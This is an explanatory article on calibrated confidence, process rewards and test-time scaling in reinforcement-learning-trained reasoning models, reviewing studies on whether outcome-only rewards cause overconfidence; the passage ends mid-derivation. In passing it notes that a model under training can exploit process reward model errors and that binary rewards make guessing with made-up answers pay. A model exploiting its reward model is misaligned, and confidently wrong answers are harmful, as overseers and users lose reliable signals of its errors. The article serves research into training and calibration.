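# Calibrated confidence and process rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

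## What do calibration, process rewards and test-time scaling mean?

Reasoning models are large language models that write a long chain of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers mostly make them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of the attempts that succeeded. Accuracy in mathematics and programming has risen steeply as a result. Separately, research on calibration examines how far users can rely on a model's own indications of when it is wrong.

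Confidence here is a number from 0 to 1, interpreted as the model's probability that its answer is correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers that a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence are correct. Checking calibration requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that an answer's correctness is fixed once the answer exists, so the probability can only reflect a predictor's limited information or computation.

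A process reward is a reward for the intermediate steps of a solution and not only for its final answer. Test-time scaling means improving answers by doing more computation when the model is in use. Calibrated confidence is relevant to both, because process rewards require some estimate of how well an unfinished solution is going, and test-time scaling often requires some way to choose between finished solutions.

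### Four ways to obtain a confidence

At each position in the text, a language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word), but it doesn't automatically produce a confidence for its whole answer. Researchers have to derive that number from the token probabilities or from another source.

The most direct way to estimate a model's confidence is to combine its token probabilities. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. This product shrinks as the response gets longer, so a thousand tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.00004. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, therefore take the geometric mean over the answer's tokens, which does not depend on length. In reasoning models, the trace usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final one,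 so the final answer's tokens are highly probable whether or not it is right. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor calibration of answer-token probabilities in their experiments to this effect.

Verbalised confidence is the number a model writes as text when prompted to state its confidence. It needs no access to the model's internals, which makes it the only cheap option for most users of commercial systems. Its typical weakness is that the reported values bunch together. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a value near the maximum more than 90% of the time.

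A third source is agreement between samples. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers match, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Correct free-form answers rarely match word for word, so researchers group the samples by meaning and measure how spread out the groups are (semantic entropy). *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out that this takes about ten times the computation. The score also describes the question rather than any particular trace, so a sound argument and a lucky guess that reach the same answer get the same score.

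Finally, a small network called a probe can compute a confidence from the model's hidden state, which is the vector of internal activations at some token. Researchers train the probe on traces whose outcomes they know. The probe in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) has two layers, and Damani and colleagues tried a linear one. A probe takes almost no compute to run and works at any point in the trace, even before there is an answer. But it requires the model's weights and labelled examples, and Wang and colleagues warn that probes often do best on the kind of problem they were trained on.

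These numbers can differ greatly for the same answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models on four question-answering datasets fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 with just the question before the answer and 0.732 with the prompt that had originally produced it. Accuracy didn't change because the answers were the same, so the models went from looking underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations to looking overconfident in all 20.

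Verbalised confidence and token probabilities do not track each other closely either. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 30 models on eight classification tasks. Averages over whole tasks correlated moderately (0.48), but the mean correlation across individual questions, where people must decide whether to accept an answer, was only 0.135. A finding that a training method improved "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence. Comparing one model's confidence as measured by a probe with another's stated confidence also mixes differences between the models with differences between the measures.

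### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence (ten bins is common), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

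Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 42 right, an accuracy of 0.7. It gives the other 40 at confidence 0.5 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.6. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Ma and colleagues also report the positive calibration error (PCE), which measures only overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the example, those bins contain the 60 answers at 0.9, and the PCE is 0.12. Ma and colleagues introduce PCE partly because ECE can fall during training when accuracy merely rises towards a confidence that was already high. PCE does not really solve this problem. If a model always reports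 0.95 and its accuracy climbs from 0.6 to 0.8, both measures drop from 0.35 to 0.15, though the model has learned nothing about its own errors.

ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all 100 answers go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.74 and the accuracy is 0.66, so the ECE is 0.08. This is half its earlier value because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other.

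A worse problem is that ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model reports 0.66, its average accuracy, for every answer, all answers land in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. The ECE is then zero, but the reported confidence is useless for choosing which answers to trust. This problem is not specific to binning, since *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that this constant forecast does at least as well as honest forecasting on the other calibration measures in use.

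AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, which ECE does not measure. It is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The 66 correct and 34 incorrect answers in the example form 2,244 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them, and 1,140 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every one would leave it unchanged. A model can therefore have an excellent AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

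The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), averaged over answers. A lower score is better. The table gives all four measures for the same 100 answers under three ways of assigning confidence.

| Confidence reported | ECE | PCE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.5 for 40 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.250 |
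| 0.7 and 0.6, the accuracy of each group | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.222 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.224 |

The last two Brier scores are close, and the standard decomposition described in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) explains why. The score equals reliability (the squared gap between confidence and accuracy) minus resolution (how far the accuracies of the groups lie from the overall accuracy) plus the uncertainty inherent in the data. For the original confidences, that is 0.028 − 0.0024 + 0.2244. The resolution is tiny because the two groups have similar accuracies, 70% and 60%, so telling them apart improves the score only slightly.

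The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the predictor reports the true probability. The proof takes one line. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p),$$

and this is smallest at $q=p$. Not every reasonable-looking penalty has the property. Under the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right does best to report 1: its expected penalty is then 0.30, against 0.42 for the honest 0.7. Anyone who wants to train a model with a calibration reward, a reward term that depends on how well confidence matches correctness, has to care about this, since training will find whatever report scores best. The logarithmic score is proper as well, but it has no upper limit, and a single wrong answer at confidence 1 costs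 infinitely much.

Two kinds of confidence can rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a language model for forecasting real events whose verbalised confidence and probe had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.758 and 0.756. But the ECE was 0.093 for the verbalised confidence and 0.044 for the probe. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time. Miscalibration of this kind is easier to fix than poor ranking.

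### Reinforcement learning with a binary reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Some developers add a small reward for the right output format, but neither reward depends on the model's confidence.

The most widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper of the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, a rollout being one reasoning trace with its answer. Each rollout $i$ receives its reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the reward into an advantage:

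$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16 to train its model R1-Zero, as it reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, the figures are +0.58 and −1.73. A rare success counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure. When all 16 answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing. (The division by the standard deviation may also bias confidence.)

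The training step then makes tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens in the others less so. Write $\rho_{i,t}$ for the probability of token $t$ of rollout $i$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. GRPO maximises the average over tokens and rollouts of

$$\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr).$$

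Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by much more than a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction in one update. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which Damani and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave out. Earlier algorithms trained a second network to estimate how good a partial answer is. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each answer with others sampled for the same question.

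### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model is asked what twelve pens cost when each pen is 3 euros and the shop takes 4 euros off any order of ten or more. The right answer is 32 euros, but the model writes three steps and answers 34. The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which someone stops the solution after each step and lets the model continue from there eight times.

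| Step | Outcome reward | Is the step correct? | Continuations that reach 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | none yet | yes | 7 of 8 |
| Twelve is at least ten, so the discount applies | none yet | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 36 − 4 = 34 | 0 | no | 2 of 8 |

With the outcome reward alone, GRPO gives every token of this rollout the same advantage, which is negative if any sibling succeeded. The multiplication and the remark about the discount then become less probable along with the faulty subtraction. *VeriGate* (2026) identifies this inability to assign credit to single steps as GRPO's main limitation. The credit errors partly average out over many rollouts, since correct multiplications appear more often in successful solutions, but that takes many samples when a trace runs to thousands of tokens. Outcome rewards can also reinforce wrong steps. A model that writes 12 × 3 = 38 and then 38 − 4 =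 32 gets the full reward because the two errors cancel.

A process reward could give the three steps 1, 1 and 0. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for such step-level rewards. It normalises the rewards of all steps in the group by their common mean and standard deviation, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. The advantage for the subtraction therefore depends only on that step's normalised reward, while the advantage for the multiplication also includes the rewards of the steps after it. In DeepSeek's comparison on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this version did better than outcome rewards.

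Step rewards usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores each step of a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of the score as $r_t=\sigma(f_\theta(x,s_{1:t}))$, where a network $f_\theta$ takes the problem $x$ and the steps so far $s_{1:t}$, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps its output to a value between 0 and 1. PRMs make mistakes, and a model under training can learn to exploit those mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for using no learned reward model, either process or outcome, on its reasoning tasks.

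A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, but there are two things it could be the probability of. One is that the step is correct. The other is that the solution will succeed from there. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, set the two out formally. For step correctness they write $r(s_i,q)=p(s_i\text{ is correct}\mid q)$ for step $s_i$ of question $q$, and multiply over the steps to score a partial solution. Success probability is the chance that the final answer comes out right if the model itself continues from the first $t$ steps:

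$$V_t=\Pr(\text{final answer correct}\mid q,\,s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

In the pens example, the correctness of a step differs from the chance of success after it. The subtraction is wrong, so its correctness is 0, but the chance of success is still 2 in 8 because the model sometimes rechecks its work. A step can also be correct without helping to solve the problem, as with "12 is 3 times 4". Multiplying the steps' probabilities of correctness widens the gap on long solutions. Twenty steps that are each 95% likely to be correct have a product of 0.36, even if the model would nearly always catch its mistakes. Success probability also depends on who continues the solution, whereas the correctness of a subtraction does not. According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the common practice of labelling steps by sampled continuations trains models on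 success probability when they are meant to judge correctness.

Of the two, only success probability is confidence in the sense used for answers, applied to a prefix (a trace cut off before its end). It has two versions. Chen and colleagues let the model continue reasoning from the cut and count how many of eight continuations succeed. Wang and colleagues insert the marker that ends the reasoning, make the model answer at once, and take the accuracy over several such answers. A promising but unfinished trace could score high by the first method and low by the second.

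### Spending computation at test time

Sequential scaling lets the model reason for longer, so that later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. A user can make a model do this, for instance by asking for a revision, but models also learn to do it in training. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily longer during RLVR although the reward had no term for length, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training changed more than the length of the traces, so we can't attribute the whole gain to longer reasoning.

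Parallel scaling samples several solutions and combines them. Majority vote, or self-consistency, takes the most frequent final answer, and it raised the same model's score to 86.7%. Best-of-N samples N solutions, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early and influential study of process rewards, used best-of-N to compare reward models. A reward model trained on judgements of single steps picked better solutions out of 500 than one trained on outcomes.

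*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for parallel scaling to work. At least one sample has to be correct (coverage), and the method of combining samples has to find it. Coverage is the easier condition to meet. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 independent samples contain a correct solution with probability 97%. But if half of the traces make the same mistake, the vote picks the wrong answer, and more samples make that more certain. Best-of-N can still select a correct minority answer if the scores are good. If they aren't, a larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick a wrong solution that looks right. Chen and colleagues measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A single answer was right 45.0% of the time. Choosing among 128 samples with an ordinary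 PRM gave 60.3%, and choosing among 512 gave 58.4%, hardly better than the 57.6% from a plain vote.

Beam search selects earlier, while solutions are still incomplete. The model writes several candidates for the next step, a PRM scores the resulting prefixes, the search keeps the best few, and the model extends each of those in several ways. This saves the computation that best-of-N would spend on finishing hopeless attempts. But the scores also need to reflect whether a prefix is likely to lead to a solution, because ranking by step correctness alone can keep prefixes that contain no errors but are dead ends.

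## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning make models overconfident?

Choosing between solutions works better when a model's confidence is reliable, so it matters whether the training that produces reasoning models also distorts their confidence. The measurements are mixed, although much of the literature assumes that it does. After outcome-only training, average confidence is usually as high as before or higher, and in some experiments confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well. But expected calibration error (ECE) falls more often than it rises.

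Researchers had linked reinforcement learning to poor calibration before it was used to train reasoning. Damani and colleagues cite a 2019 study of machine translation and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) as early evidence of the problem. At that time, developers mostly trained chat models on human feedback. People compared answers, a reward model learned their preferences, and the language model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the verbalised confidence of such models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. RLVR rewards correctness rather than human approval, so we can't infer its effect on calibration from these older results.

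### The same model before and after training

The cleanest test is to measure one model's confidence before and after training it with an outcome reward. To interpret the results, it helps to know that ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others cancel in the averages but not in the ECE. Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin.

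Damani and colleagues trained Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so many had no clear answer in the text. After training, they asked the model to state its confidence, which it had been neither asked nor rewarded for doing during training. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%) and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

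Accuracy plus ECE, which approximates average confidence when a model is overconfident, rose from 0.93 to 1.00 with training, both on HotpotQA, the familiar task, and on the other datasets. The simplest reading is that confidence rose by about the same amount everywhere, from a level that was already far too high. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, and it worsened on the other datasets, where accuracy stayed flat.

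The figures after training match those of a model that reports a confidence of 1 for every answer. Such a model would have an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate. The trained model's AUROC is 0.50, and its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate (0.37 on HotpotQA, 0.46 elsewhere). AUROC fell only slightly in training because the base model's was already just 0.54.

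A second run, on 15,000 mathematics problems, gave similar results. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 56.1% to 72.9%. On five datasets outside mathematics, ECE rose from 0.45 to 0.49, this time even though accuracy also rose by almost five percentage points.

A change of prompt can move ECE as much as the training did, so the rise on unfamiliar tasks may be limited evidence of overconfidence. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on the other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the base model's level.

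Ma and colleagues report the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning raises confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its long-reasoning mode switched off, for about 120 steps of GRPO on competition mathematics. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. But when confidence was taken from token probabilities, ECE over five mathematics sets fell from 0.311 to 0.248, as accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. Their argument that calibration got worse therefore relies on PCE, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

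PCE counts only some of the bins in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE when both use the same bins, yet the reported PCE is 0.362 and the reported ECE is 0.248. Either the two measures used different bins, or the PCE calculation divided by the number of overconfident answers instead of all answers. In the second case, PCE would be the average gap among overconfident answers only, and it could rise while total overconfidence fell. For verbalised confidence, the figures are consistent with the definitions and both measures improved, with ECE falling from 0.435 to 0.372 and PCE from 0.426 to 0.363.

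The rise in average confidence is also hard to reconcile with these figures. The trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 is roughly 40%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would put ECE above 0.5, but the reported ECE for token probabilities on that test is 0.370. The curve of rising confidence must therefore compute confidence differently from the ECE. AUROC is a better sign of harm in this experiment, because a general rise in confidence leaves it unchanged. It fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for verbalised confidence.

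But a very similar experiment had the opposite result. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the same collection of mathematics problems, and repeated the run with three random seeds. The ECE of verbalised confidence fell from 0.472 to 0.199, and AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.775. The drop in ECE almost equals the gain in accuracy (from 43.9% to 70.6%), so average confidence probably stayed near 0.9. The higher AUROC is still a real improvement, even though the training did not reward it.

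In a separate run on programming problems, ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.182, a drop nearly twice as large as the gain in accuracy. If the base model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have fallen during training. Calibration also improved on problems outside the training domain. The model trained on programming had an ECE of 0.335 on mathematics, and the model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.315 on programming, both well below the base model's. Fan and colleagues call RLVR models systematically overconfident, and an ECE of 0.2 justifies that description, but their data don't show that training made the overconfidence worse.

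Ma's and Fan's teams used different prompts, training lengths and test sets, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Chance could also explain some of it, since Fan and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.07 for the programming ECE. A single run with a single prompt is weak evidence about a change of a few hundredths.

Wang and colleagues measured confidence with a probe instead. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek's R1. They trained one probe on this model and a separate one on the model after GRPO. Across five mathematics sets, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.101 to 0.130, while accuracy rose from 54.3% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that outcome-driven training did not improve calibration.

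But PCE was flat, at 0.066 before and 0.065 after. The rest of the ECE comes from underconfidence, which grew from 0.035 to 0.065. Subtracting the underconfident part from the overconfident part gives the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and this went from three points too high to zero. So the average result is not a case of growing overconfidence at all. The individual sets differ:

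| Test | ECE before | ECE after | PCE before | PCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| AMC | 0.067 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.089 | 0.108 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.195 |

Overconfidence increased only on the two AIME sets, which are the hardest. On MATH-500, where the model gets 89% right, the probe's confidence was too low. This pattern may be due more to the probe than to the model, since we would expect it from a probe that was trained on only 80 problems and whose output partly reflects their average success rate, whatever the test.

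ECE fell on all three tests outside mathematics, from 0.182 to 0.130 on programming, from 0.336 to 0.154 on logic and from 0.177 to 0.110 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the starting model, ECE changed in the opposite direction on two tests, falling from 0.169 to 0.132 on AIME 2025 and rising from 0.218 to 0.272 on GPQA.

Training a fresh probe for each model was a sensible precaution, because confidence estimators fitted before reinforcement learning can fail after it. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted six estimators on a base model and then applied them to a model that reinforcement learning had trained to act as an agent. Those that used fine-grained information about the model's trajectory deteriorated most. One fell from an AUROC of 0.741 to 0.567, and another from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no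 better than guessing. An estimator that relied less on such information stayed at 0.66, and another improved from 0.627 to 0.689. The old estimators no longer fitted the model's changed behaviour, which is a practical problem for anyone who monitors a model with a probe, but a separate one from overconfidence.

The next table lists the main results. The last column gives accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on average confidence. The bottom row instead gives the exact average confidence, which can be calculated from PCE.

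| Experiment | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | verbalised | 0.397 → 0.630 | 0.53 → 0.37 | ≤ 0.93 → ≤ 1.00 |
| Same model, six other datasets | verbalised | 0.533 → 0.539 | 0.40 → 0.46 | ≤ 0.93 → ≤ 1.00 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | token probabilities | 0.490 → 0.604 | 0.311 → 0.248 | ≤ 0.80 → ≤ 0.85 |
| Same model, mathematics | verbalised | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | ≤ 0.90 → ≤ 0.95 |
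| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | verbalised | 0.439 → 0.706 | 0.472 → 0.199 | ≤ 0.91 → ≤ 0.91 |
| Same base model, programming | verbalised | 0.455 → 0.581 | 0.418 → 0.182 | ≤ 0.87 → ≤ 0.76 |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | probe | 0.543 → 0.621 | 0.101 → 0.130 | 0.57 → 0.62 |

For verbalised confidence and token probabilities, whether training raises or lowers ECE depends largely on how much it improves accuracy on the given test. ECE is therefore a poor way to settle whether reinforcement learning makes models overconfident. Either way, users still face the overconfidence that remains after training, which is large in every row but the last.

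### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Some of the overconfidence might come from fine-tuning in general, not reinforcement learning in particular. In an Amazon study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which directly raises the probability of the labelled answer. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 500 examples of either commonsense multiple-choice questions or content moderation. They tested each model on the dataset it was trained on and on another of the same kind. They measured confidence as the probability of the single token that states the decision, such as "B" or "Unsafe".

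Supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.168 before training, 0.148 after GRPO and 0.060 after supervised fine-tuning. The order was the same in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. GRPO was usually more accurate, by about three points on average.

The base models were already extremely overconfident, and GRPO lowered ECE in all 12 combinations. The study's abstract is therefore easy to misread when it describes RLVR as producing "extremely overconfident models". Accuracy plus ECE was between 0.97 and 1.00 for every base model and every GRPO model, so confidence had almost no room to rise and stayed near its maximum while accuracy improved. Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute most of the fall in ECE to higher accuracy.

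The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the supervised models answer immediately with one token, whereas the GRPO models reason first. A preceding trace makes the decision token highly probable however the model was trained, so a supervised model trained on full reasoning traces might look just as overconfident by this measure. The result is still useful to people who need a calibrated classifier and can do without the reasoning.

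Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Tülu 3, a version of the open model Llama-3.1-8B with a published checkpoint from each stage of training. They asked every checkpoint the same 22,267 short factual questions, measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted the answers with confidence of 0.95 or above. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

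| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference training | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident answers from a calibrated model should be wrong at most 5% of the time, and only the base model meets that standard. RLVR adds confident errors, but most of the increase happened before it. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the answers that raters preferred, contributed the most. The direction of these changes is probably more reliable than their size, because the tables in Huang and colleagues' paper give different figures for the same models. The base model has 63 confident errors in one table and 38 in another, and its accuracy also differs.

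The two studies used very different supervised fine-tuning, which may explain why their findings about it seem to contradict each other. The Amazon team fitted the probability of the correct label on the kind of question it later tested. Tülu 3's supervised stage used 940,000 examples of mixed tasks, none of which tied token probabilities to accuracy on obscure facts.

The Tülu results also show why the choice of baseline matters. A reasoning model can look overconfident compared with a pretrained base model but well calibrated compared with an ordinary chat model, because the chat model has already been through the training stages that caused most of the loss of calibration.

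### Reasoning models compared with other models

The strongest evidence against overconfidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model answered a question and then picked one of ten confidence ranges, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Across six datasets, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

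Higher accuracy can't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On TriviaQA's factual questions, a Qwen model trained on R1's traces was only slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5-Instruct (72.7% against 71.8%), but its ECE was much lower (0.042 against 0.129). On another factual dataset, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than its counterpart but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

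Qwen3 can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights, so comparing the two modes should have been especially informative. Its reported ECE on TriviaQA is 0.063 with long reasoning and 0.207 without. However, the row for Qwen3 with reasoning is identical to the row for a different model, QwQ, in every column of both main tables, including accuracy. One row was presumably copied over the other, so the results for one of the six reasoning models are unreliable, and we can't tell which.

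The study's other experiments don't depend on that row. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after each tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence. In the reasoning models, calibration mostly improved as the trace went on, although accuracy on these factual questions changed little. The ordinary models' calibration didn't improve steadily. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 remove the detours from one model's traces, leaving only the steps that led straight to the answer. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150). Deleting only the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt contained three examples of such exploratory reasoning, with ECE for GLM-4 falling from 0.150 to 0.029.

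These comparisons vary how a model reasons, but not whether it has been through outcome-only reinforcement learning. The Qwen model in the example learned to produce long traces by supervised imitation, with no reinforcement learning. The ordinary models had received the kind of post-training that made Tülu 3 more confident and more often confidently wrong. So a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart because it considers alternatives before committing to an answer, even if reinforcement learning has raised its confidence. The finding is therefore compatible with the before-and-after measurements, which address a different question.

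Damani and colleagues report that *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found reasoning models to be overconfident. The models can become more so when they reason more deeply, although introspection can help. This is partly consistent with the results of Yoon and colleagues, whose reasoning models were better calibrated than the alternatives but still overconfident. Their Qwen model, for example, rarely reported a confidence below 55%. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, calibration did not reliably improve. Reconsidering an answer seems to improve calibration up to a point, but longer reasoning alone does not.

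The other study, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models decline questions that have no answer. Damani and colleagues report that fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at this. Because this result concerns the effect of fine-tuning, it is closer to a before-and-after comparison than Yoon's. But a model could assign a low probability to its answer and still give it, if training never rewarded it for holding back. Models could therefore become worse at abstaining without a change in calibration, though the distinction may not matter to a user who receives a made-up answer.

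### Larger and newer models

The before-and-after experiments on RLVR described here all used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Repeating them on a leading commercial model would require the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, which developers generally don't release. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) among their evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but those models are old by late-2026 standards. The size of the effect in current frontier models is an open question.

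There are reasons to expect either answer. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size, which is encouraging if the trend continues. But frontier models get more than a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and their high accuracy can hide overconfidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 0.05, lower than that of nearly every model in this section.

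## Why would rewarding only correct answers cause overconfidence?

A binary reward ignores the model's confidence, so it can only affect confidence indirectly. Researchers have proposed four ways this could happen: guessing carries no penalty, probability concentrates on a few solutions, GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts the update, and the answer's tokens only repeat a decision already made during the reasoning. These explanations are compatible because they concern different kinds of confidence. But none of them directly covers the most common measurement, which is the verbalised confidence of a model that never had to state its confidence during training.

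### Guessing costs nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and a blank both score 0. A student with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p$ points from answering and none from leaving a blank, so answering is the better choice even at $p=0.01$. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, says in a talk of the same name that current evaluations give "I don't know" the same score as an error.

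Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The examiner picks a threshold $t$, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$ while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score from answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

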